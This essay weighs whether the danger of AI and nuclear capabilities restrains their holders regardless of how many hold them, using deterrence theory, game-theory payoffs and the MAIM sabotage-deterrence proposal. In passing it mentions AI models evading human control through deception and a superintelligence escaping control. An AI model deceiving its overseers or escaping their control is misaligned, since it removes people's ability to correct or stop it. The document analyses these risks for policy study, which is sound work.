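# Whether dangerous AI capabilities restrain developers independently of how many hold them

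## Two explanations of why holders of dangerous capabilities hold back

A dangerous capability is the ability to cause harm on a very large scale, for example with a nuclear weapon, an engineered pathogen or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. States and companies that could build or use such a capability sometimes decline to, and writers on international relations and on AI disagree about why. The danger explanation is that a sufficiently destructive capability makes anyone who holds it cautious, however many others hold it. The distribution explanation is that caution depends on who has a lead, how many rivals there are, and whether they can check one another. AI developers should grow more careful as their systems grow more powerful if the danger explanation is right, but they may not if the distribution explanation is right, because a rival may be close behind.

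Here, a holder is any state, company or person able to use a capability, whether they built, bought, copied or stole it. A developer is a holder that builds the capability, which in AI mainly means the companies training the most advanced models. The danger effect is how much restraint changes when a capability becomes more destructive but the number and relative position of its holders stay the same. The number effect is how much restraint changes when the number of holders changes but the capability's destructiveness stays the same.

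NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives examples of capabilities that make an AI model dangerous: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Evading control is a shared danger, meaning that the harm falls on every party no matter who causes it.

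AI is also unusual because the dangerous part is mostly a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) defines a model's weights as the parameters that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so that it acquires some of the same abilities without anyone copying the file.

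### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint means choosing not to take an available step, or delaying it, so a state with no uranium or physicists is not showing restraint by going without nuclear weapons. A holder can show restraint in building a capability, releasing it to customers or the public, using it, or passing it on to others.

Releasing an AI model is easy to confuse with passing on its capability. A developer that sells access through its own servers has released the model, but can still watch what customers do with it and cut them off. If the developer publishes the weights, it has passed the capability on and cannot take it back.

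Writers also often fail to distinguish building a capability from using it. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) defines technological restraint as refraining indefinitely from "the development, or at least deployment" of a technology, which covers both weapons that were never built and weapons that were built but left in storage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States might make a preventive war over AI less likely, uses the word more narrowly, for how a country behaves once it gains a decisive advantage. It treats never developing that advantage as a separate option.

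In the 1950s the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons but showed very little restraint in building them. In 1954 and 1955 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower that defending Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and islands near Taiwan, would require nuclear weapons. Eisenhower rejected the advice. In the same decade the US military added nuclear artillery, atomic land mines and nuclear anti-aircraft weapons to its deployed forces. The long record of nuclear non-use is therefore weak evidence that anyone will refrain from *building* a dangerous AI system.

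With AI, the decision to build may matter a great deal, because outsiders would struggle to check any later promise. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that verifying the complete deletion of a trained model is prohibitively difficult, and that containing one would mean extending restrictions to whatever hardware could run it, which is much harder than restricting training. The paper also calls for restraint over weaker systems that could speed up AI development or be modified into something catastrophic.

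### Three sources of restraint

Retaliation is punishment by another holder after an attack. It can deter only if another holder exists, survives the attack and knows whom to punish. Strategists call weapons that can survive an attack and strike back a second-strike force. In the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against Chinese soldiers and civilians, while the usual reading is that the threat of a reply in kind kept Hitler from using them against Britain or the United States. The threat of retaliation mainly discourages use. It gives a state little reason not to build a weapon and some reason to build one, since a state without the weapon cannot retaliate with it.

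Fear of harming oneself, through an accident or loss of control, can restrain a holder even when no one else has the capability. A laboratory with the world's only sample of a lethal virus would still have reason to secure it. Fear of economic self-harm also fits this explanation, although it requires a trading partner. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank pointed out what this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank.

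Norms and penalties work only if someone can react to what developers do. Those who react can all be people who could never build the capability themselves, such as voters, courts, regulators and insurers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected and compared the judgments of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, for fear of a public and regulatory backlash. But people outside the developer must be able to find out something about what it is doing. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in the 1970s despite a treaty that banned them but had weak provisions for verification.

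Nye (2016), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, argues that the difficulty of tracing a cyberattack does not hinder three alternatives to punishment: defences that deny the attacker any gain, ties that make the attack harm the attacker too, and taboos. This seems right for defences and ties but too strong for taboos, since nobody can shame an unidentified attacker.

Of these sources, only fear of harming itself restrains a lone holder that no one is watching, so the danger explanation in its pure form must depend on that fear.

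### How a rival can blunt the fear

A developer that fears harming itself with a dangerous capability has a reason to hold back even if it has no rivals. A rival can weaken that reason, because holding back protects the developer less if someone else is going to take the risk anyway.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* examines this with simple two-player games. Each player chooses whether to build, and loses one unit by building. In the ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth ten units, so building is the better choice whatever the other does. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units, so neither has a reason to build, even if the other is building. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and if the players survive, the arms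 race payoffs apply. Each player's best move in this third game is to do what the other does.

The article fixes the chance of destruction at 50%, but its payoffs work for any chance p. One player's expected payoff is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

If the rival holds back, building is the better choice only while p is below 45%. If the rival builds, it is the better choice until p reaches 90%. So it takes twice as much danger to stop a player whose rival is building. Above 90%, holding back is better whatever the rival does, and the danger explanation holds exactly. Between 45% and 90%, the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. AI Impacts says clearly that the numbers are invented, so the thresholds are not estimates, but the game shows that both effects can occur in the same situation,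 at different levels of danger.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He supposes a 50% chance of human extinction if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor rushes, there is a strong argument for rushing too. If the competitor goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which a better position among the survivors may well not justify. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The situation can be more hopeful still if a second project brings its own separate chance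 of disaster, which the AI Impacts game leaves out, because going slowly may then be the only sensible choice for both sides.

Carlsmith also notes the weak point, which is that a player who does not believe in the risk will rush regardless. The danger effect depends on how dangerous the holder believes the capability is, and a capability can be extremely destructive without its holder believing so.

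Defenders of the distribution explanation expect the middle range, or something worse, to be normal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more guarded. It says competition can push developers, firms and states into risks they would prefer to avoid, but does not always do so, and that liability, coordination or the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

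### Number, lead and equality

"Distribution" can refer to the number of holders, the lead, or equality, which can each change separately. The lead is how far one developer is ahead of its nearest rival, usually measured in months. Equality is how evenly capability is spread across the whole group. If five companies build advanced AI, and the top two are a month apart while the other three trail by years, there are five holders and the lead is short, but the group is very unequal.

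Scholars of war make the same distinction. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) reports arguments that different numbers of great powers bring different types and levels of danger, and others that transitions in the balance of power raise the risk of war. In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, Mansfield (1992) split the concentration of power into the number of major powers and the inequality among them. Both influenced war, and the effect of each depended on the level of the other. War was more frequent at middling levels of overall concentration than at low or high ones, so a study that covered only part of the range could find either that concentration causes war or that it prevents it.

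An AI developer's lead affects how much it gives up by holding back. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer far enough ahead slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where slowing down means falling behind. Burning a lead fits the distribution explanation well. Dropping out would be much better evidence for the danger explanation, because the developer gives up its position while its rivals remain.

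Relative position can affect restraint even when the number of holders stays the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. It would be a mistake to cite this result as an effect of the number of holders.

Part of the number effect, however, is arithmetic. If each of n holders independently has a chance q of taking some harmful step, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5%, that is 5% for one holder, about 40% for ten and about 64% for twenty, even though no individual is less careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even agents who all want the common good will act more often than is optimal if each relies on their own judgment,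 since it takes only one who overestimates the benefits. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that this is not a flaw in agents as such, because those who know they are fallible can allow for it and act less readily. That would lower q, but the chance that at least one holder takes the step would still rise with n if q then stayed constant.

### A two-by-two test

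The distribution explanation has two versions, which make opposite predictions about how the number of holders affects restraint. In the racing version, more rivals create more pressure, which reduces restraint. Restraint increases with the number of holders in the checking version, because more parties can punish a reckless one. The table lists what each version and the danger explanation predict when danger is low or high and holders are few or many.

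| | Few holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| **Low danger** | Danger: little restraint. Racing: some restraint, if the leader is well ahead. Checking: little restraint, as few can punish. | Danger: little restraint, the same as with few. Racing: very little restraint. Checking: some restraint. |
| **High danger** | Danger: strong restraint, even from a sole holder. Racing: restraint for as long as the lead lasts. Checking: little restraint from a sole holder, who has nobody to fear. | Danger: strong restraint, the same as with few. Racing: little restraint, as each expects the others to go ahead. Checking: strong restraint, if holders can identify an attacker and strike back. |

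The danger effect is the change down a column, and the number effect is the change along a row. The pure danger explanation requires a large change down both columns and none along either row. High danger with many holders is the cell that distinguishes it from the racing version. That cell can't distinguish it from the checking version, because both predict strong restraint there. The case that can is a single holder of something very dangerous. Mixed answers are also possible. In the AI Impacts game, a 70% chance of ruin stops a player whose rival holds back but not one whose rival builds, so the size of the danger effect depends on what the rival does.

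A fair test compares cases that differ in only one factor. If danger and the number of holders both change, and restraint changes too, either explanation could account for the result. Nuclear history has this problem from the start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and the United States tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952, so the number of holders and the power of the weapons rose within three years of each other. A norm against nuclear use also grew over the following decades, which adds a third factor.

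Danger can also directly affect how many hold a capability. Governments have the most reason to stop the spread of the most destructive technologies, so high danger and few holders tend to occur together, and caution in these cases could come from either. *Paths Untaken* describes a surprising array of strategically promising technologies that states delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt, but a technology with no holders can't be used to compare few holders with many. In AI, danger and the number of holders rise together, because the leading models become more capable while open-weight models reach the previous level within months.

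Formal models and laboratory experiments are stronger evidence on this question than their simplicity might suggest, because they can hold one factor constant. But this makes them less realistic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that how far such results apply to real AI development depends on their assumptions and conditions.

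## International-relations arguments from nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years, and for much of that time each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons, but they never went to war with each other directly. Many scholars of international relations credit the weapons for this. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further and concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war even less likely. He expected states that face nuclear weapons to be careful whatever the balance of forces, which looks like the purest form of the danger explanation, but his argument also includes a condition about how the weapons are distributed.

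### From enormous costs to caution

Waltz (1981) argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that because no authority stands above states, each has to look after its own security, and that states are more careful about going to war when they expect to lose more from it. For example, in 1853 and 1854 Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia, planned vaguely and blundered into the Crimean War. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could each see that he might lose everything, and both were exceedingly cautious.

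He then separates uncertainty about winning from uncertainty about surviving. A country fighting with conventional weapons does not know whether it will win, but it can expect its suffering to be limited even if it loses. Japan, for example, attacked the United States in 1941 hoping to hold a defensive perimeter for a year or two, until the Americans settled for a compromise. With nuclear weapons, a country does not know whether it will survive. It can also hardly underestimate the damage, because any warhead that gets through can wreck a city.

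It follows that retaliation can deter even when it is unlikely. Waltz gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates the point. Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody retaliates and loses L if somebody does, and puts the chance of retaliation at r. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − r)G is greater than rL, or equivalently if r is below G/(G + L). If L equals G, attacking is worthwhile at any chance of retaliation below 50%. If L is 99 times G, a 1% chance is enough to deter the attacker.

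This helps explain how a threat of nuclear retaliation can deter even though it seems empty. Once an attack has destroyed a country's cities, its leaders gain nothing by destroying the attacker's cities and may provoke a further blow. Waltz answers that an attacker would have to risk its own survival on the victim's leaders being that reasonable. In a conventional world a country can sensibly attack if success is probable, but in a nuclear world it has to be sure of success. His argument requires leaders only to be averse to catastrophic risks, not good at calculating.

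The last step in the argument is that relative strength stops mattering, because a state that can be sure of doing terrible damage in reply gains nothing from having more warheads than its enemy. Waltz wrote that the United States was as safe with ten thousand warheads to the Soviet Union's six thousand as it had been when the ratio favoured it more. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had defined sufficient damage as destroying a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz thought such estimates absurdly high. A small nuclear state might deter attack with ten real weapons and ten dummies, so long as its enemies believed that some would survive.

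Waltz kept this view after the Cold War had begun to wind down. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) again contrasts conventional with nuclear logic and calls nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes a 1988 article in which Waltz wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states approaches zero.

### The nuclear revolution and the unit veto

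Scholars call the wider idea the nuclear revolution. Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* begins with the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the American military's chief purpose had been to win wars and from then on must be to avert them. The political scientist Robert Jervis and others refined the idea.

Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, attributes the superpowers' caution to how destructive a nuclear war would be, how evenly the destruction would fall, and how fast it would come. He emphasizes "mutual kill" more than overkill. A country can win a war by ending up better off than before or, in a weaker sense, better off than if it had given in. Britain did not gain from the Second World War, but it fared better than if it had given in to the Nazis. An all-out nuclear war would have no winner in either sense.

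The speed of nuclear war matters because it removes the chance to stop. In a long conventional war, either side can open negotiations when its losses become intolerable, but nuclear powers cannot count on having the time to do so, or on controlling events. During the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Russia because of a navigational error, and Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". Jervis also cites a study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke that found that states challenging a deterrent threat had nearly always believed they could calculate and control the risks. That belief is harder to hold when leaders fear an unintended war.

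Three decades earlier, Morton Kaplan had described the limiting case in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), a hypothetical international system that he called the unit veto system. Every actor in it can destroy any attacker, even though it cannot prevent its own destruction. An actor therefore does not need to match its enemies' strength or find allies to make up the difference. In a conventional balance of power, a weak state is safe only if others join it against the strong.

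Waltz argues that a group of middling nuclear powers cannot upset the balance by pooling their forces, because using them may be suicide and no state will trust an ally to make that decision. This is a strong form of the claim that restraint does not depend on how capabilities are distributed, since it covers relative size, leads and alliances.

### Why caution needs a second holder

But the argument depends on whether anyone else has the weapons. If r is zero in the formula above, attacking is worthwhile for any gain, however large L is. L measures what somebody else can do in reply, so making the attacker's weapon more destructive does not raise L.

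Waltz accepts this, observing that nobody has used nuclear weapons when two or more states had them, and that nuclear threats had more effect while only one country could make them (the American monopoly is a single case, and historians dispute how much its threats achieved). His view therefore fits the checking version of the distribution explanation, except that he thinks the important change comes when a second holder acquires a force that can strike back, and that more warheads on either side change little after that.

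Waltz does think that later nuclear states add some restraint. Once several states have nuclear weapons, an aggressor can't be sure how any of them will react, even to an attack on a country that has none. South Korea could not use a bomb against the North without wondering what China and Russia would do. Waltz also argues that difficulty identifying an attacker can restrain states. If somebody attacked a country anonymously, the victim might blame a nuclear-armed Libya and take the opportunity to hit it, so Libya would have to be careful even in its rhetoric. But this difficulty can also weaken restraint, because a state that may be punished for what others do has less to gain by behaving well.

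In Waltz's account, some restraint does not depend on a second state having nuclear weapons. He says that a leader who strikes first to disarm an enemy risks condemnation by his own people, by the world and by history, and that some inhibitions are "simply human". The leader of the only nuclear-armed state could feel these inhibitions too. But Waltz gives them a minor role. He says leaders are ultimately inhibited because they cannot be sure that a first strike will destroy all the enemy's warheads, and because of the damage that even a few surviving warheads could do.

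These arguments concern the use of nuclear weapons, but the same logic encourages states to build them. Waltz lists seven motives for acquiring nuclear weapons. Two of those he considers most important are that an adversary has them and that an ally might not risk its own cities to defend the state. Britain and France both doubted that the United States would retaliate for an attack on Europe.

### Are survivable forces easy to build?

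If r depends on a force that survives attack, the argument holds only to the extent that the force would survive. Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) at the RAND Corporation after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In it he attacked the belief that having the bomb automatically provided deterrence. The Defense Post (2024) quotes his summary that deterrence means "a capability to strike second". The more exposed the American force was to a surprise attack, the more tempted the Soviet Union would be to launch one.

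Wohlstetter listed the hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, and in war it has to survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets in spite of civil defence. If a warhead has an even chance at each of the five wartime hurdles, only about 3% succeed. In a later article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called a guaranteed second strike the most critical item on the American agenda for the 1960s, and neither automatic nor easy to achieve.

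Waltz replies that the attacker, not the victim, needs certainty, because even three per cent of a hundred warheads could destroy three cities. The attacker has to know how many weapons the victim has, where they all are, and that nobody will move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90% of them, but would not guarantee the rest. Nuclear weapons are small and fairly light, and Waltz asks why governments couldn't hide them if people fear that terrorists could.

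This reply is stronger for warheads than for command. Hidden missiles may survive independently of one another, but launching any of them depends on the same decision. An attack that kills the leadership or cuts its communications could prevent all of them from being launched, so a large stock of hidden weapons does not by itself make r large. The attacker's beliefs about the victim's command system then matter as much as its knowledge of the missiles.

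The Soviet Union also did not have a secure retaliatory force as soon as it had nuclear weapons. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, classifies periods by what each side could still do after absorbing an all-out strike. It lists an American monopoly until 1952, three years after the first Soviet test, then a "delicate balance" until 1961, American superiority from 1962 to 1967, and mutual deterrence only from 1968. If these dates are roughly right, both sides were cautious in the Cuban crisis even though the United States had a large advantage. That supports Waltz's view that even an imperfect force deters, though one crisis can't show how close deterrence came to failing.

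Each new holder also goes through a period when it has a weapons programme but nothing to retaliate with. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's early nuclear facilities, and Israel bombed an Iraqi one in 1981. Waltz thinks such attacks accomplish little, and that the Israeli attack made Arab states more determined and more secretive. Even so, the spread itself creates the temptation to attack, because existing holders have a reason to strike before the newcomer's force is ready.

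### Organisations and accidents

The best-known debate on the subject is between Waltz and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz and Sagan 1995), Waltz argues that more nuclear states may be better and Sagan that more will be worse. They disagree about who makes the decisions. Waltz treats a state as one actor that wants to survive, while Sagan treats it as a set of military and civilian organisations that have their own routines, interests and blind spots and may not do what the state's survival requires.

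He applies this to three requirements of stable deterrence. States must not launch preventive wars while a rival is building its first weapons, but military officers may favour such wars more than civilians do. States must also build forces that can survive an attack, but a military service may prefer bombers and bases that suit its traditions. Finally, they must prevent accidental and unauthorised use, but complicated systems fail in unexpected ways, and organisations have reasons to hide their failures instead of learning from them.

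Waltz had already answered several of these worries in 1981. He argued that soldiers may be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. New nuclear states will have expert technicians, since they could not have weapons without them. The older nuclear powers kept control even while their forces were crude and their relations were bitter. He also noted that Idi Amin of Uganda, one of the rulers whom Westerners thought irrational, quickly stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come.

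These replies mostly concern what people want, whereas Sagan doubts that organisations reliably achieve it. An air force whose leaders sincerely want to avoid nuclear war can still send a U-2 over Russia during a crisis. Jervis thinks the possibility of accidents is part of what makes leaders careful, while Sagan sees it as the reason to want fewer nuclear states. A risk has to be real to frighten anyone, so some of the caution that deterrence produces depends on an occasional chance of disaster.

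The record does not settle the debate between Waltz and Sagan. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls it an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. No state used a nuclear weapon in the 76 years between the first Soviet test in 1949 and the start of 2026. If the risk were constant and independent from year to year, that run would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk of almost 4%. Secrecy makes the risk harder to estimate, because known close calls may be only a fraction of the total. Zatsepina cites a 2014 study of such incidents in which Patricia Lewis and colleagues judged the risk of inadvertent use to be higher than people had thought.

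### The superpowers went on competing

The superpowers spent heavily pursuing nuclear superiority, which is odd if superiority is useless. Jervis collects statements by American officials who cared greatly about relative advantage. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to prevent the Soviet Union from gaining the ability to do considerably more damage to cities and industry than it would suffer. A secret White House memorandum of the same year defined sufficiency as emerging from a nuclear war in "discernably better shape" than the Soviet Union.

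Jervis regards this way of thinking as apolitical, because it leaves out whether the side in better shape would still regret having fought. Waltz likewise treats the competition as a mistake about strategy. He argues that forces need to be compared with the enemy's only if they are meant to fight and win, rather than just to deter. He admits that both superpowers had moved towards war-fighting forces over the previous two decades. In his view, planners prepare options that presidents and party chairmen would shy away from using.

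More recent critics doubt that competing for nuclear advantage was a mistake. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a nuclear stalemate is hard to reach and that an enemy may escape from it, for example by finding and destroying weapons that had seemed safe. Better sensors and more accurate missiles make this easier. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that American leaders in the later Cold War doubted how secure mutual vulnerability was and competed for the military and political advantages they expected to gain.

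None of this competition ended in war, which supports defenders of the nuclear revolution on the question of use. But the destructiveness of the weapons did not stop leaders building more, whether they competed out of confusion or good sense. More fundamentally, the critics argue that caution in using the weapons may itself depend on the balance of forces. If one side became able to destroy nearly all the other's weapons, r would fall towards zero, and so would the restraint. Restraint is therefore independent of the balance only while neither side can disarm the other.

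### Other reasons for the long peace

Mueller (1988) argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the weapons were not needed to prevent a third world war. The leaders who might have started one remembered the second, which killed about 50 million people. Both superpowers were satisfied with what they had won. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest, and both sides believed that a small war could grow into an intolerable one. Mueller compares nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and conventional world war to jumping from the fifth. The higher jump may be more terrifying, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

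Mueller thinks American industry alone would have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. During the Second World War, the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and over half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier, while fighting two enemies of its own, and Stalin was deeply impressed. The American lead in atomic weapons also did not prevent the Korean War, which Stalin at least went along with. Mueller quotes the historian Evan Luard, who noted that poison gas and bacteriological weapons had not deterred war before 1939.

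Jervis answers that conventional war is less catastrophic than the fifth-floor comparison suggests. The Second World War destroyed the regimes that began it, but most people in those countries survived and many went on to prosper. With conventional weapons, at least one side can hope to gain from a war, and some victories are quick, such as Germany's in 1939 and 1940 and Israel's in 1967. He argues that without nuclear weapons, states would keep looking for ways to win with few losses, and occasionally one would believe it had found one.

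In terms of the formula, Mueller argues that L was already large enough by 1945, and G small enough, that increasing L changed very little. This is compatible with a danger effect that levels off once war is terrible enough. Mueller concedes that nuclear weapons probably add some insurance in extreme cases, such as another Hitler or a power desperately afraid of losing an arms race. Mueller and Jervis disagree mostly about where the effect begins to level off.

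They agree that satisfaction with the status quo partly explains the restraint, which is more awkward for Waltz. Jervis points out that a state may rationally start a war it expects to lose if it believes that not fighting would be worse. If a state expects to lose S by holding back, it will attack when r, the probability of losing L rather than gaining G, is below (G + S)/(G + L). With G at 1 and L at 99, the threshold is 1% for a contented state but 21% for one that expects to lose 20 by doing nothing. Jervis therefore doubts that nuclear weapons in the hands of strongly dissatisfied countries would reproduce the American–Soviet pattern. Waltz answers that nobody would press a nuclear power so hard, but this relies heavily on its enemies' judgment.

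Nuclear weapons may make smaller conflicts safer to start. Jervis cites Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox", in which neither side dares to escalate and both therefore feel freer to use limited force. Waltz wrote in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that states with nuclear weapons have never fought one another. Jervis had already noted that Russia and China fought very small skirmishes on their common border when both were nuclear powers. The record supports the narrower claim that nuclear states have not fought large wars with one another.

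### A norm against use

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945 against enemies that had none. She examines the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars, and argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain the restraint. In her account, people came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable in themselves. Anti-nuclear movements and governments without the weapons helped build this norm, which eventually shaped which options American leaders considered legitimate.

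The taboo argument differs most clearly from Waltz's on the smallest weapons. A taboo forbids low-yield warheads as well as large ones, even if a low-yield warhead would do less damage than a heavy conventional bombardment. Waltz's argument rests on destructiveness, which gives no reason to treat the two alike, and he suggests that early use of very small warheads on the battlefield might stop a war from escalating. If destructiveness alone produced restraint, small nuclear weapons should have been the first to be used again.

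The possible reactions of third parties partly answer his argument. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but its Soviet and Chinese allies did, so an American president still had to fear their response. This explanation does not fit Iraq in 1991 well. But the United States was winning that war easily by conventional means, so its restraint is weak evidence that the norm would hold under pressure. Experiments that ask members of the public when they would approve of nuclear use offer another test.

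The weapons' destructiveness probably contributed to the norm, since it led people to campaign against them. But the norm took years to develop, and an equally destructive new technology would not have one at first. Unlike the argument from retaliation, Tannenwald's account allows for restraint by a sole holder, but only if others could see and judge its conduct.

### Counting holders and counting pairs

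Waltz reasons mainly about two hostile states at a time. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, ask what happens across a whole system as more states acquire nuclear weapons. They assume that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has the weapons, but that fear of retaliation makes nuclear use unlikely if both do. Under these assumptions, as more states acquire the weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

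Counting pairs of states gives the same pattern. Ten states form 45 pairs, and the result depends on how many states in each pair hold the weapon.

| Holders among ten states | Pairs with one holder | Pairs with two holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 |

If a pair of states is dangerous only when exactly one of them has nuclear weapons, and every pair is equally likely to quarrel, the risk is highest when half of all states have them. Only nine of the 193 members of the United Nations do, which makes 1,656 such pairs, and a tenth nuclear state would raise the number to 1,830. By this count, the model implies that another state should not acquire nuclear weapons unless about half the world is going to follow.

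Most of those unequal pairs will never fight. If two states are enemies and one already has the bomb, arming the other removes the most dangerous unequal pair, even if it creates many harmless ones. This is presumably why the paper's title includes the word "selective". Bueno de Mesquita and Riker conclude that spread may be less dangerous than asymmetry. They report evidence that deterrence works as they assume, but their result depends heavily on treating the right-hand column as safe.

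Two holders of nuclear weapons form one pair, nine form 36, and n form n(n − 1)/2. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of nuclear war in a year, and the pairs are independent, the annual risk is 0.1% with two holders and about 3.5% with nine. To keep the total at 0.1% with nine holders, the risk for each pair would have to fall by a factor of about 36. On the same crude count, a world of 193 nuclear states would be safer than the present one, which has nine, only if two states that both had nuclear weapons were less than one-eleventh as likely to have a nuclear war as two states of which only one had them.

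Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that a crisis between India and Pakistan does not change the risk of war between the United States and Russia, and that no ally joins in. The calculation also gives Britain and France the same chance of war as India and Pakistan, which is plainly wrong. If crises tend to happen at the same time, the chance of at least one war is lower than the formula gives, but the chance of several at once is higher.

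Waltz argues that a Soviet move in Europe might cause France or Britain to retaliate and so bring in American forces. He thinks such worries complicate Soviet calculations and strengthen deterrence. But he also notes that Soviet leaders justified many of their medium-range missiles by the threat from China. Those missiles alarmed Western Europe, and some NATO countries concluded that they needed new American missiles, which then worried the Soviet Union. More nuclear-armed states can therefore lower the risk between one pair of rivals while speeding up an arms race between another.

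He also thought the number of great powers mattered, and he credited part of the long peace to there being only two. Two powers each know who threatens them and can measure the threat, but among several, responsibilities are unclear and states misjudge one another. He expected nuclear weapons to spread without creating new great powers, because a great power also needs a large economy and strong conventional forces. He could therefore favour more nuclear states while still preferring a world led by two great powers.

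The pairs may also differ in how their members understand deterrence. Zatsepina argues that Russian doctrine gives more room to coercion, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation than Western doctrine, so a move one side intends as a warning may look to the other like preparation for attack. Each additional holder brings its own doctrine and has to interpret the signals of every existing holder.

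## Deterrence and balance-of-power arguments about AI

Waltz expected states to hold back from using nuclear weapons because others could retaliate. Some writers on AI want a similar threat to deter states earlier, while they are still building the dangerous system. Others propose giving the system to everyone, having the leading state bind itself, or relying on existing nuclear weapons. They mostly mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many fear that the only state to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in everything indefinitely.

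### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). They argued that a state that seeks AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation can deter states from trying.

Deterrence requires a rival to detect an AI project, see it as a threat to its survival, and make the developer expect an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, think detection is feasible because most AI companies have lax security. They would tie the threat mainly to "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and a small lead might quickly become overwhelming.

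The rival must also be able to carry out the sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists increasingly severe methods: cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to power and fibre connections, assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across a continent. If all this is believable, the developer should prefer to hold back.

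Under MAIM, superintelligence endangers the developer's rivals, which gives them a motive to attack. The developer holds back because it expects an attack, and it would not have this reason if nobody could reach its data centres, however destructive the system inside. Hendrycks and Khoja stress the risk that a superintelligence could escape control and harm the developer too, but a government that dismisses this risk still has a reason to stop if its rivals take it seriously enough to attack.

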